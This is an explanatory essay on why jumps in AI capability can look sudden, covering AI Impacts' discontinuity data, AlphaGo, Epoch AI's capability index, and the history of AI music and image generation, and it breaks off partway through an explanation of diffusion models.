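# Why jumps in AI capability look sudden, and how to judge whether a demonstration will last

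## What a jump in AI capability is and how its size is measured

An AI capability is something that an AI system can do at a stated rate of success under stated conditions, such as beating a professional Go player in four games out of five. New capabilities often seem to arrive suddenly. People who have never heard of the research type a sentence, get back a convincing song or photograph, and reasonably conclude that something has just happened, although researchers may have been making worse versions for years. In some cases, progress did speed up abruptly. In others, the public met an old capability through a new product, or a test gave no credit for partly correct answers. Telling these cases apart requires a definition of a sudden advance and a way to measure its size.

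Much of the confusion comes from treating three dates as one: when a method first worked in research, when it became usable, and when the public noticed. These dates can be years apart and need not come in that order. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which began carrying messages in August 1858. It took sixteen hours to send a 98-word message and failed after about a month. New York celebrated the cable with a parade on Broadway, but a cable that stayed in service came only eight years later, so the public noticed the transatlantic telegraph long before it was much use. OpenAI built ChatGPT on models that developers had already been paying to use for months, so in that case the public noticed last.

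The first date is easy to miss because first versions tend to be bad. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) gives the laser as an example. The first one, in 1960, made a spot too faint to photograph for publication, yet surgeons were operating on eyes with lasers within eighteen months. Korzekwa thinks a poor start followed by quick improvement is common, but gives about even odds that at least one of the essay's four proposed patterns is mostly wrong.

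### Models, loss and benchmarks

Most current AI systems are models, which are large mathematical functions with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. A training program gives the model an example, compares the model's prediction with the right answer, shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats. The total number of arithmetic operations in this process is called the training compute, and it is a rough measure of how much hardware and money were used.

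The model often predicts a token, one of the small units into which developers cut text, sound or images. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In base 2, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1, a probability of one eighth gives a loss of 3, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. The model's loss is the average over a long text, and lower is better.

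Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. Researchers describe this with a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from training compute, the amount of data and the size of the model, often well enough to forecast the loss of a large training run from small ones. But people want to know whether a model can pass an exam or repair a program, so they test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring. A scaling law for loss does not by itself predict which tasks a model will manage at a given loss, so new abilities can still come as a surprise.

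### Counting a jump in years

A jump is a rise well above what the previous trend predicted. Metres, kelvins and exam marks have no common unit, so AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI progress may unfold, converts every rise into time:

*jump in years = (new value − value the trend predicted) ÷ earlier rate of progress per year*

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example. Five years ago a technology stood at 600 units and had been gaining 2 a year, so the trend puts it at 610 today. A new development takes it to 800. The extra 190 units equal 95 years of progress at the earlier rate, made all at once.

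When AI is progressing faster, a jump of the same number of points represents less time. If the best score on an index rises 16 points a year and a new model scores 12 points above the trend, the jump is 12/16 of a year, or nine months. If the trend were 8 points a year, the same 12 points would be eighteen months.

The size of a jump, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, can depend far more on the shape of the earlier trend than on its slope. Conventional explosives went from about half the power of TNT to about twice its power, weight for weight, in roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, measured this jump in doublings and found that it equaled roughly 6,000 years of progress. A straight line through the same figures gives about three million years.

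AI Impacts generally assumed that progress followed either a linear or an exponential trend, and switched to a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row. A burst of progress after a long pause does not count as a jump if it only catches up with the old trend.

### What AI Impacts found in 37 trends

The group used this measure to find out how easily large jumps can be found in the history of technology, and where. It collected around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. It then looked for a related metric with usable historical data for each suggestion. It dropped many for lack of data, which left 37 trends (38 by the project page's count), including ship tonnage and deaths from syphilis. The group classed a deviation of more than ten years as moderate and one of more than a hundred years as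 large. A researcher then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to call the deviation "robust".

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) found ten events that were both large and robust. The sizes given here come from that investigation.

| Event | Year | Metric | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
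| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
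| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 superconductor | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these events share a mechanism that bears directly on AI: steady improvement in one respect doesn't affect the record until something else passes a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster after 1903, but they could not set an Atlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' first machine, given enough range, would have been only about six years ahead of the ocean liners. When a plane finally made the crossing in 1919, sixteen years of gains in speed entered the record at once. The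 missile is a clearer example, because anything that coasts across an ocean unpowered has to start at thousands of miles an hour. The first rocket to cover the distance was therefore bound to beat the record by a wide margin, and someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted it.

Other jumps happened because someone decided to spend the money. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern* about five times heavier than any earlier ship, but the trade it was built for never filled it. The German army seems to have wanted the Paris Gun mainly for its effect on Parisian morale. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for all other metrics.

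Jumps also tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at some point in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

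About a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump, but this isn't a base rate for technology in general because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a separate list of technologies and estimates that about 4 of 50 had such a jump, though its author suspects that figure may still be too high.

Whether a development counts as a jump, and how large a jump, can depend on the metric and the trend it is compared with. Nuclear weapons were a jump in energy per kilogram but showed no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable was faster than ships for short messages, but ships were faster for anything over about 1,400 words. Naval ship sizes fit a curve that accelerates towards infinity better than they fit an exponential, and measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern*'s jump falls from 400 years of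 progress to 11 or 13. Sparse data can also create apparent jumps. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each register as a jump of over a thousand years, quite possibly because the records of earlier gins are so poor. Grace still expected corrections to add or remove no more than three of the ten events.

Only two of the case studies concerned AI, and neither showed a jump of ten years. AlexNet, a neural network that cut the error rate in the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend only two years long. Progress in chess was so smooth that a single point in 2008, four years ahead of the trend, stands out. The chess ratings come from thousands of games on standard hardware, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, whereas Go programs were not required to run on standard hardware.

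### AlphaGo and the price of hardware

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* estimates that Go programs had played better than human beginners since about 1987. In 2006, a new search method called Monte Carlo tree search raised them to strong amateur level on a small board. A team of 15 to 20 people at Google DeepMind then combined that search with neural networks to build AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015. The president of the British Go Association called that victory a "large, sudden jump in strength". In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

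Go players and programs have Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, put the average gain of Go programs since the 1970s at 84 points a year. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, looked at DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on different machines. On the smallest, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo played at around 2,200, only slightly above the best earlier programs, Crazy Stone and Zen. On the largest cluster, with 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, it played at well over 3,000. At 84 points a year, the roughly 800 points gained from the extra hardware alone equals about ten years of progress. This estimate is rough because the rating scales differ and the 84-point average includes AlphaGo's successors.

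AlphaGo was about a decade early compared with the Go programs people had actually run, but it may have been barely early compared with the same programs on equal hardware.

The hardware explanation is incomplete, though. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, puts the gain from spreading AlphaGo over a cluster at only about 200 points. Most of the 800 points therefore came from better equipment inside a single machine. But Facebook's rival program already used 64 graphics chips, more than any single-machine AlphaGo, and never got past amateur strength. The comparison is imperfect because Facebook's program had fewer ordinary processors. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power accounts for 49 percent of the variation in the strength of Go programs, compared with 88 percent in chess, so better methods may explain much of the rest in Go.

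Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, regards AlphaGo as a real break. In a passage reproduced in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he grants that it contained very little new technology, but says its ingredients still "wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". Brundage and Yudkowsky are answering different questions. Holding hardware fixed makes sense for measuring how much the ideas had improved, but not for predicting what a rich laboratory might announce next year, because a budget can rise tenfold much faster than a method improves.

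The size of a jump also depends on where the trend starts. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from the progress of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, so AlphaGo came one year later than he expected. Progress slowed after his prediction, and by 2015 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, was among those who thought victory was a decade away.

### The record of general capability

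Google DeepMind argued in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that large jumps in general capability are unlikely as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually, even if performance on particular tasks jumps. General capability covers many tasks, and there is no reason to expect performance on all of them to jump at the same time. AlphaGo is not a counterexample, because Go is a single task and the jump in performance came with a jump in hardware. Emergent abilities, which are skills that appear in large models and could not be predicted from smaller ones, are not counterexamples either, as long as they appear one at a time.

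Testing the argument requires a long record of many skills at once. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes one that Epoch AI, a research organisation, built from nearly 40 benchmarks. A statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from all the results together, so that models which never took the same tests can be placed on one scale. The units are arbitrary, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Eight points is roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

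Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year on this index until around April 2024 and have gained about 15 a year since, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Growth in METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete, sped up by 40 percent around October 2024. A newer fit of the index, with scores into the summer of 2026, separates models by type. The highest score has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older kind. Reasoning models work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, and laboratories train them heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

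Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible curves on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, the curve that fit best had a one-off rise when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before.

Under the formula for jumps, the size of that rise depends on the trend used. The best score in June 2024 was 130.0, and OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6 that September. At the trend of 8 points a year, the best score in September would have been 131.8, so the jump was about seven months of progress. But from GPT-4 in March 2023 to June 2024, the record had climbed only 3 points a year, and at that rate o1-mini was two years ahead.

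Since then, the record has risen steadily. Between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, which set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, no model arrived more than about two months earlier than expected from the previous record and a rate of 14 points a year. The uncertainty in each score is larger than most of the steps between records, so small jumps could go unnoticed, but a jump equal to several years of progress would still be visible.

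The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. It has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest change. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and a laboratory can train on the result. Epoch AI warns that skills that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

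## How computers came to make realistic music

Music is one of those hard-to-check skills. No computer can mark a song right or wrong, and researchers never agreed on a score for comparing the generated songs of 2020 with those of 2026, so nobody can say how many years of progress a given music system represented. But the history does show that researchers had most of the parts needed for realistic songs before 2023, in separate systems. To turn a typed sentence into a finished song, they needed a way to shrink recordings to a manageable length, a model that could continue them, a link between words and sounds, and enough speed that users would wait for the result.

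### Scores without sound, and sound without structure

*Jukebox* (Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues, 2020) traces computer-generated music back to 1957, when Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson composed scores with Markov chains. A Markov chain picks each note at random, with odds that depend on the notes just before it. The result can make sense from one note to the next, but the method doesn't give the piece an overall structure.

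Neural networks could take more of the earlier music into account. Silveira, Morais and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics*, describe a 2017 network that produced piano performances with expressive timing and loudness but little structure over longer passages. Music Transformer (2019), a type of network that relates each new note to all the earlier notes within a fixed window, kept themes going for much longer. Note-level models could already fool people in a narrow style. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, mention DeepBach, a 2017 model whose chorales were hard to tell from Bach's own.

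All these models produced lists of notes, with a pitch, a time, a loudness and an instrument for each. A person or a synthesizer still had to play them. A list of notes also can't specify a particular singer's voice or the sound of a distorted guitar in a small room.

WaveNet (2016) took the opposite approach and produced the sound itself. A digital recording is a list of samples, which are measurements of the sound wave, and a CD has 44,100 of them per second. WaveNet predicted one sample, added it to the list, and predicted the next. This method can in principle make any sound, but it was slow and could not produce musical structure. A four-minute song at CD quality has about 10.6 million samples, each of which needs its own prediction, and a chorus that returns after a minute returns about 2.6 million samples later. Before Jukebox, models that worked directly on sound had produced pieces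 of about 20 to 30 seconds.

### Jukebox, 2020

OpenAI's Jukebox combined the two approaches. It used transformers, as the note-level models did, but applied them to compressed sound instead of notes.

The team began by training a compressor. An encoder turns a short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, then replaces that list with the closest match from a table of 2,048 learned lists. The position of the match in the table is the code for that stretch. A decoder turns codes back into sound. Training adjusts the encoder, the table and the decoder together until the decoded sound resembles the original.

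Jukebox had three compressors, which used one code for every 8, 32 and 128 audio samples respectively. The finest preserved the sound well. The coarsest lost much of the high end, but it turned a song into a sequence of codes 128 times shorter than the original sequence of samples. Dhariwal and colleagues had first tried a single compressor with three levels, but nearly all the information went through the finest level and left the coarsest almost empty. Training three separate compressors solved this.

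Three transformers then generated new codes. The largest, with 5 billion adjustable numbers, predicted the coarsest codes one at a time, as a language model predicts tokens. The other two filled in the middle and fine codes, each guided by the level above, and the decoder turned the fine codes into sound.

To steer the result, the team labelled each stretch of training music with its artist, genre and position in the song. The position was enough to get plausible openings and fade-outs, sometimes with applause. But the singing was mostly babble, so the team also gave the model the lyrics. They had each song's words but not the timing, so at first they spread the letters evenly over the song's length, which worked surprisingly well except on fast hip-hop. They then used existing software to separate the voice from the instruments and match each word to the moment it was sung. With these timed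 lyrics, and with training limited mainly to songs in English, the singing became intelligible.

OpenAI trained Jukebox on 1.2 million songs it had scraped from the web, about half of them in English. Training the largest model took four weeks on 512 graphics chips, and adding the lyrics took another two weeks. Jukebox could then produce several minutes of rock, jazz or hip-hop with recognizable singing. OpenAI released the code, the trained models and thousands of samples it had not hand-picked.

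So a computer could make a song with vocals in 2020, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. One reason is that the songs had no repeated choruses. The largest transformer could take 8,192 codes into account at once. At 128 audio samples per code and 44,100 samples per second, that is about 24 seconds of music. A four-minute song has about 83,000 codes, ten times as many, so by the time a second chorus was due, the model could no longer take the first into account. Dhariwal and colleagues heard music that stayed coherent within 24 seconds and kept a similar texture after that, but they never heard a chorus or melody repeat.

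The other reason was speed. For each minute of music, Jukebox took about an hour to generate the coarse codes and another eight hours to generate the finer ones. A four-minute song would take about 36 hours and would sound scratchy. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) classes Jukebox and its predecessors as proofs of concept rather than usable tools.

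### Shorter codes and a way around missing captions

Jukebox needed about 5,500 fine codes for each second of sound. SoundStream, a compressor that Google researchers introduced in 2021, needed far fewer because it described each stretch of sound in several passes. Its encoder turns each frame of sound, which lasts a fiftieth of a second in the systems described here, into a list of numbers. The compressor finds the closest entry in a table and subtracts it from the list, then repeats this on the remainder with a second table, and so on. The first code gives a rough version of the sound, and each later one corrects it.

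A few small tables can describe an enormous number of sounds in this way. With four tables of 2,048 entries each, the compressor stores only 8,192 entries but can form about 17.6 trillion (2,048⁴) combinations. A single table would need that many entries to be as precise.

AudioLM (2022) addressed long-range structure. Codes from a compressor like SoundStream record fine acoustic detail, which makes them hard to predict far ahead. AudioLM added a second kind of token, at only 25 per second, from a network that had learned to fill in hidden stretches of audio. These tokens capture the broad course of the music but little of its texture. AudioLM generated them first, as an outline, and then generated the detailed codes to match. It could continue speech or piano music coherently for dozens of seconds, but users couldn't describe what they wanted in words.

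Connecting words to music was difficult because captioned audio was scarce. Image generators were trained on huge collections of captioned pictures, but earlier text-to-audio models were trained on less than 5,000 hours of captioned sound. Music is also harder to caption than a picture, because a sentence about a whole piece leaves out when things happen in it.

In *MusicLM*, Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues (2023) found a way to train a text-to-music model on recordings that had no captions. They relied on MuLan, a pair of networks trained on 44 million recordings with loosely related text. One network turns a recording into 128 numbers, the other turns a sentence into 128 numbers, and training had made the two lists similar when the recording and the text belonged together. While training MusicLM, the researchers described each recording with MuLan's numbers for it. When someone later typed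 a request, they used MuLan's numbers for the sentence instead. MusicLM could therefore learn from 280,000 hours of uncaptioned music and still respond to text.

MusicLM otherwise worked like AudioLM, generating an outline first and then SoundStream codes. It produced clips of up to five minutes and did better in listening tests than the earlier text-to-music systems Mubert and Riffusion. It also inherited MuLan's weaknesses. According to *Sparks of Large Audio Models* (2023), it handled negation badly and did not follow the order of events in a description. Google did not release the model.

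Five months later, *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023) introduced Meta's MusicGen, which replaced MusicLM's three stages with a single transformer. Its compressor, EnCodec, describes each second of sound in 50 frames with four codes per frame. Predicting those codes one after another would take 200 steps per second of music. MusicGen instead staggers them, so that each step predicts the first code of one frame, the second code of the frame before, the third code of the frame before that, and so on. Each frame's later codes can still build on its first, rough one to correct it, and 30 seconds of music takes 1,503 steps instead of 6,000. Meta trained MusicGen on about 20,000 hours of licensed music and released it, and other researchers built much of their later work on it.

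A separate line of research used diffusion, the method behind most image generators, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Riffusion, released in 2022, was a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion retrained on spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. The new pictures it generated were then converted into audio. Latent diffusion models such as AudioLDM and Moûsai applied the same process to compressed sound. Each step works on the entire clip, so a longer piece needs more computation per step but no more steps. That makes diffusion attractive for full-length tracks, and one of the Stable Audio models produced instrumental pieces of up to 4 minutes 45 seconds in a single pass.

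The table shows how much each system shortened a four-minute song. The systems also differ in sound quality, since Jukebox worked at 44,100 samples per second, MusicGen at 32,000 and MusicLM at 24,000.

| What the model predicts | Per second | In four minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw samples at CD rate | 44,100 | 10,584,000 |
| Jukebox, fine codes | about 5,500 | 1,323,000 |
| Jukebox, coarse codes | about 345 | about 83,000 |
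| MusicLM, detailed codes | 600 | 144,000 |
| MusicLM, outline tokens | 25 | 6,000 |
| MusicGen, steps of four codes | 50 | about 12,000 |

For a four-minute song, Jukebox had to predict about 1.7 million codes across its three levels. MusicGen needed only 12,000 steps, about 145 times fewer, which made it much faster. But its window was only 30 seconds, barely longer than Jukebox's, so it could make a piece that long only by repeatedly continuing from the last part of what it had produced. It had not solved the problem of the missing chorus.

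### Why 2023 looked like a break

Modrzejewski and colleagues date the change to early 2023, and regard MusicLM as the first text-to-music system to combine good sound, pieces lasting minutes, and a published design that others could reuse. Someone following the research could have expected most of this. Jukebox had produced singing from supplied lyrics in 2020, SoundStream had compressed music well in 2021, and AudioLM had kept piano music coherent in 2022. Riffusion accepted typed requests before MusicLM did. The new systems were a step back from Jukebox in one respect, because neither MusicLM nor MusicGen could sing lyrics that a user supplied.

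But listeners judge the whole song. A song that sounds good is little use if it loses coherence after ten seconds or takes a day and a half to make. Each research system fell short on at least one of sound quality, coherence and speed, so improvements in the others made no difference to the public. Aeroplanes and the Atlantic speed record followed the same pattern.

The size of the break is hard to judge. Dhariwal and colleagues thought listeners' average ratings were "not very meaningful" for music and judged Jukebox's samples themselves, so there is no rating from 2020 to compare with later ones. The number of prediction steps needed to generate a song fell 145-fold in three years, but this doesn't measure the song's quality, and there is no earlier trend to compare the fall with.

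### Suno and Udio

Suno, released in 2023, and Udio, released in April 2024, turned this research into products. A user types a style, with or without lyrics, and gets back a song with vocals and accompaniment. Neither company has published a technical report, so outsiders don't know which of the methods they use. Record companies sued both firms in June 2024 over the recordings they trained on.

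Published research gives some idea of the problems the companies had to solve. In a song, the words must fit the melody, the voice must remain the same person's, and the band must accompany the singer. Academic groups first split up the job. SingSong (2023) generated an accompaniment for a recorded vocal, and other systems generated the vocal first and the backing second. Seed-Music, a commercial framework whose developers did describe it in 2024, used both token prediction and diffusion. According to its documentation, Udio generates about 30 seconds at a time, which the user then extends in 30-second steps. Jukebox also built long songs piece by piece, but Udio's users can hear each piece and reject it before going on.

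Researchers outside the companies caught up within about a year. In 2025 they released YuE, which makes songs of up to five minutes, and DiffRhythm, which takes seconds to generate a song with vocals lasting 4 minutes 45 seconds. At the rates Dhariwal and colleagues gave, Jukebox would have needed about 43 hours for a song of that length.

### What has improved since 2023

The missing chorus is largely a problem of length, and researchers have tackled it by compressing songs further and by planning them. DiffRhythm 2 compresses music to 5 frames per second, so a four-minute song takes only 1,200 frames. Each frame is a list of continuous numbers that holds far more information than one of Jukebox's codes. The DiffRhythm models can therefore process much more of a song at once.

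Many newer systems divide the work between a planner and a renderer. The planner, a language model, writes a plan such as a melody, a score or a rough outline, and the renderer, a diffusion model, produces sound to match it. This extends AudioLM's use of an outline to entire songs. One weakness is that the renderer is trained on accurate plans taken from real songs, but in use it has to work from the planner's plans, which can contain mistakes. Developers have therefore started to train renderers on flawed plans.

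Developers also train on people's preferences. They collect judgments about which of two songs is better, or build a model that predicts such judgments, and then adjust the generator to produce songs more like the preferred ones. This helps with faults that are easy to hear but hard to define, such as a dull melody or an unstable voice, but it can make the output less varied. Of the 25 song generators from 2025 and 2026 that Modrzejewski and colleagues tabulate, 11 were trained this way.

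Music systems now train on far more audio than before. Qwen-Music, a 2026 system, learned from more than five million hours, around 250 times as much as MusicGen. In its developers' blind tests with experts, it matched the strongest commercial systems. Suno, which reached version 6 in September 2026, now accepts audio, images and video as references and lets users edit songs and work on separate instrument tracks. Some research models run fast enough to accompany a live musician.

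None of this required a new basic method. Modrzejewski and colleagues compared 105 systems in October 2026 and found that by 2023, researchers already knew every generative method in their tables. Later systems differ in how they compress sound, whether they plan first, and what further training they receive. The finding can't cover Suno and Udio, the two best-known products, because nobody outside the companies knows how they work.

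The finding suggests that the songs of 2026 owe more to three years of building on the first break than to a second one. It doesn't show which changes made the difference, because the systems in the tables were trained on different music, at different scales, and their developers tested them in different ways. One study compared token prediction with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, using the same training data and network design for both. Neither method was better overall.

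### How realistic the songs are

Producing a convincing song once is easier than producing one every time, and listening tests differ considerably in the songs they use. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) paired songs that ordinary Suno users had posted on Reddit up to February 2025 with human recordings from a collection assembled in 2019, before Suno existed. They asked 308 people whether one, both or neither of the songs in a pair came from AI, without telling them that every pair contained one AI song and one human song.

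When the two songs were paired at random, listeners who picked one as the AI song were right 53 percent of the time, no better than chance. When the songs closely resembled each other, they were right 66 percent of the time, or 75 percent if the songs had lyrics. This is probably because two songs in the same style differ in fewer ways, so an odd-sounding voice is easier to notice. Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music.

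These percentages leave out the 43 percent of cases in which listeners said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. If those count as failures, listeners identified the AI song only about a third of the time. But the result for random pairs depends on just five Suno songs, and people presumably post songs they are pleased with. The advantage for similar pairs is also less certain than it appears. In a fuller analysis that allows for differences between listeners and pairs, chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about one time in ten.

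*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, run in September 2024, in which people heard instrumental tracks by Suno and by a human producer. Among the roughly fifty listeners who got no labels, 56.9 percent correctly sorted the upbeat pair, but only 13.7 percent correctly sorted the calm one, much worse than guessing. Most listeners evidently heard a difference between the calm tracks but thought the human one was the AI's. There was only one pair of each kind, and the producer also used digital instruments, so the results are better evidence about these four tracks than about music in general. The researchers used AI tracks from a single round of generation rather than choosing the best of many.

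Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri cite a 2025 survey of 9,000 people by the streaming service Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos, in which 97 percent could not distinguish AI music from human music. That percentage depends heavily on what counts as failing. Someone who guesses at random will be right about a single track half the time, but will get three tracks all right only one time in eight. The survey fits the other evidence that most people can't reliably tell the difference, but it doesn't mean that listeners mistake AI songs for human ones 97 times in 100.

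People can mistake an AI song for a human one without liking it. In an experiment with 178 people, using music from Suno and Stable Audio, Stammer and colleagues found that a listener's general attitude to AI best predicted how much they liked the tracks. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's listeners slightly preferred the AI tracks overall, but more of them thought the human tracks conveyed the intended mood.

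### The trouble with automatic scores

Listening tests are slow and hard to compare. Silveira and colleagues went through 150 papers on music generation from a leading conference and found that only five provided a working link to the questions they had asked listeners. Researchers therefore lean on automatic scores, above all the Fréchet Audio Distance. To calculate it, they run a collection of real clips and a collection of generated ones through a fixed audio model, which turns each clip into a list of numbers. They then compare the two collections:

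*distance = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)*

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average lists for the two collections, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the numbers vary within each, and tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting table. A lower distance means the collections are more alike.

The score takes little computation and requires no listeners, but it depends on the audio model and the choice of real clips, so figures from different papers are usually not comparable. A small collection of clips tends to make the distance too large. More seriously, Modrzejewski and colleagues report that the score agrees only weakly with listeners' preferences in recent generated music. A lower distance can therefore show that a model's output has become statistically more like real recordings, but not that people would rather listen to it.

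Newer scores come from models trained to predict human ratings. Some agree with listeners better than older scores do, but they have biases too. One family learned to associate genre with quality and rated pop too highly. Some developers also use such a model to train their generator, and a high score from that same model is then no longer independent evidence of quality. No accepted measure can yet distinguish a song that develops over three minutes from one that merely sounds good at every moment.

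## How computers came to make realistic images

Image researchers, unlike music researchers, settled on a common score, so we can check whether generated pictures improved suddenly. Most people first saw these pictures in the summer of 2022, but the big improvement in the score came in December 2021, with a method introduced in 2015.

### Small pictures from captions

Computers could illustrate sentences before neural networks were used for the task. WordsEye, built in 2001, analysed the grammar of a description, then chose, sized and placed three-dimensional objects to match (Yu, Xu and colleagues, *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, 2022). It could show only objects that someone had already modelled.

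Mansimov, Parisotto and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Images from Captions with Attention*, trained a neural network called alignDRAW to generate images from captions. It learned from 82,783 photographs of everyday scenes in the MS-COCO dataset, each with at least five captions. It drew patches onto a canvas in a series of steps, giving every word of the caption a weight at each step. The school buses in the training captions were all yellow, but alignDRAW could make something bus-shaped in red, green or blue. It could also make a scene that nobody had photographed, such as a stop sign flying through a blue sky. But its pictures were blurry and only 32 pixels wide, and its cats were hard to tell from its dogs.

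Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, made sharper pictures. A GAN trains a discriminator to distinguish real pictures from those made by a generator, and trains the generator to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) used GANs to make pictures of birds and flowers from detailed captions. By 2019, GANs that took no captions could make pictures, especially of faces, that people sometimes couldn't distinguish from photographs. But GANs worked best on one kind of subject at a time. When they had to follow captions about any subject, they distorted objects or put them in absurd places.

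### DALL-E and CLIP

OpenAI announced DALL-E in January 2021. Like Jukebox, OpenAI's song generator from the year before, it used a compressor to turn data into tokens and a transformer to predict them. The compressor reduced a 256-by-256-pixel picture, which takes 196,608 numbers to store, to a grid of 1,024 tokens (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*). The transformer took in the caption and then predicted the image tokens one at a time.

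DALL-E's main advance was breadth. Its training data contained 250 million captioned pictures from the internet, about 3,000 times as many as alignDRAW's. It could draw a tapir made of accordion, and in a test on MS-COCO captions, raters found its picture more realistic than a leading GAN's 90 percent of the time. But OpenAI had picked each picture from 512 attempts. The compressor also lost fine detail, such as the texture of fur or the writing on a shop, so the pictures looked soft. DALL-E did not reliably match descriptions to objects either. Asked for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put both animals in sweaters.

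OpenAI used CLIP to pick the best attempts. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced this pair of networks, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP works like MuLan, the pair of networks behind MusicLM, but with pictures instead of recordings. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains how the two networks learn to produce matching lists of numbers for a picture and its caption. N pictures and their N captions form N² possible pairs. The training program adjusts both networks so that the lists for the N true pairs become more alike and those for the N² − N false pairs become less alike. For 1,000 pictures, there are 1,000 true pairs and 999,000 false ones.

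The similarity between the two lists then serves as a score for how well any picture fits any sentence. CLIP cannot make pictures, but hobbyists such as Ryan Murdock and Katherine Crowson soon found they could attach it to an image generator and keep changing the picture to raise the score.

### How a diffusion model works

The method that overtook DALL-E's was already six years old. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) proposed it eight months before alignDRAW appeared. The method borrows from the physics of systems that drift into disorder. It destroys the structure in the data a little at a time and trains a network to reverse each small step.

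In training, a program takes a real picture and mixes it with random noise:

*noisy picture = a × picture + b × noise*

The numbers *a* and *b* depend on how far along the process is. At the start, *a* is close to 1 and *b* close to 0. At the end, *a* is close to 0 and nothing of the picture is left. The program picks a point in the process at random, gives the network the noisy picture, and has it predict the noise. It then adjusts the network to reduce

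*loss = average of |actual noise − predicted noise|²*

Nobody has to label anything, because the program added the noise and therefore has the right answer.

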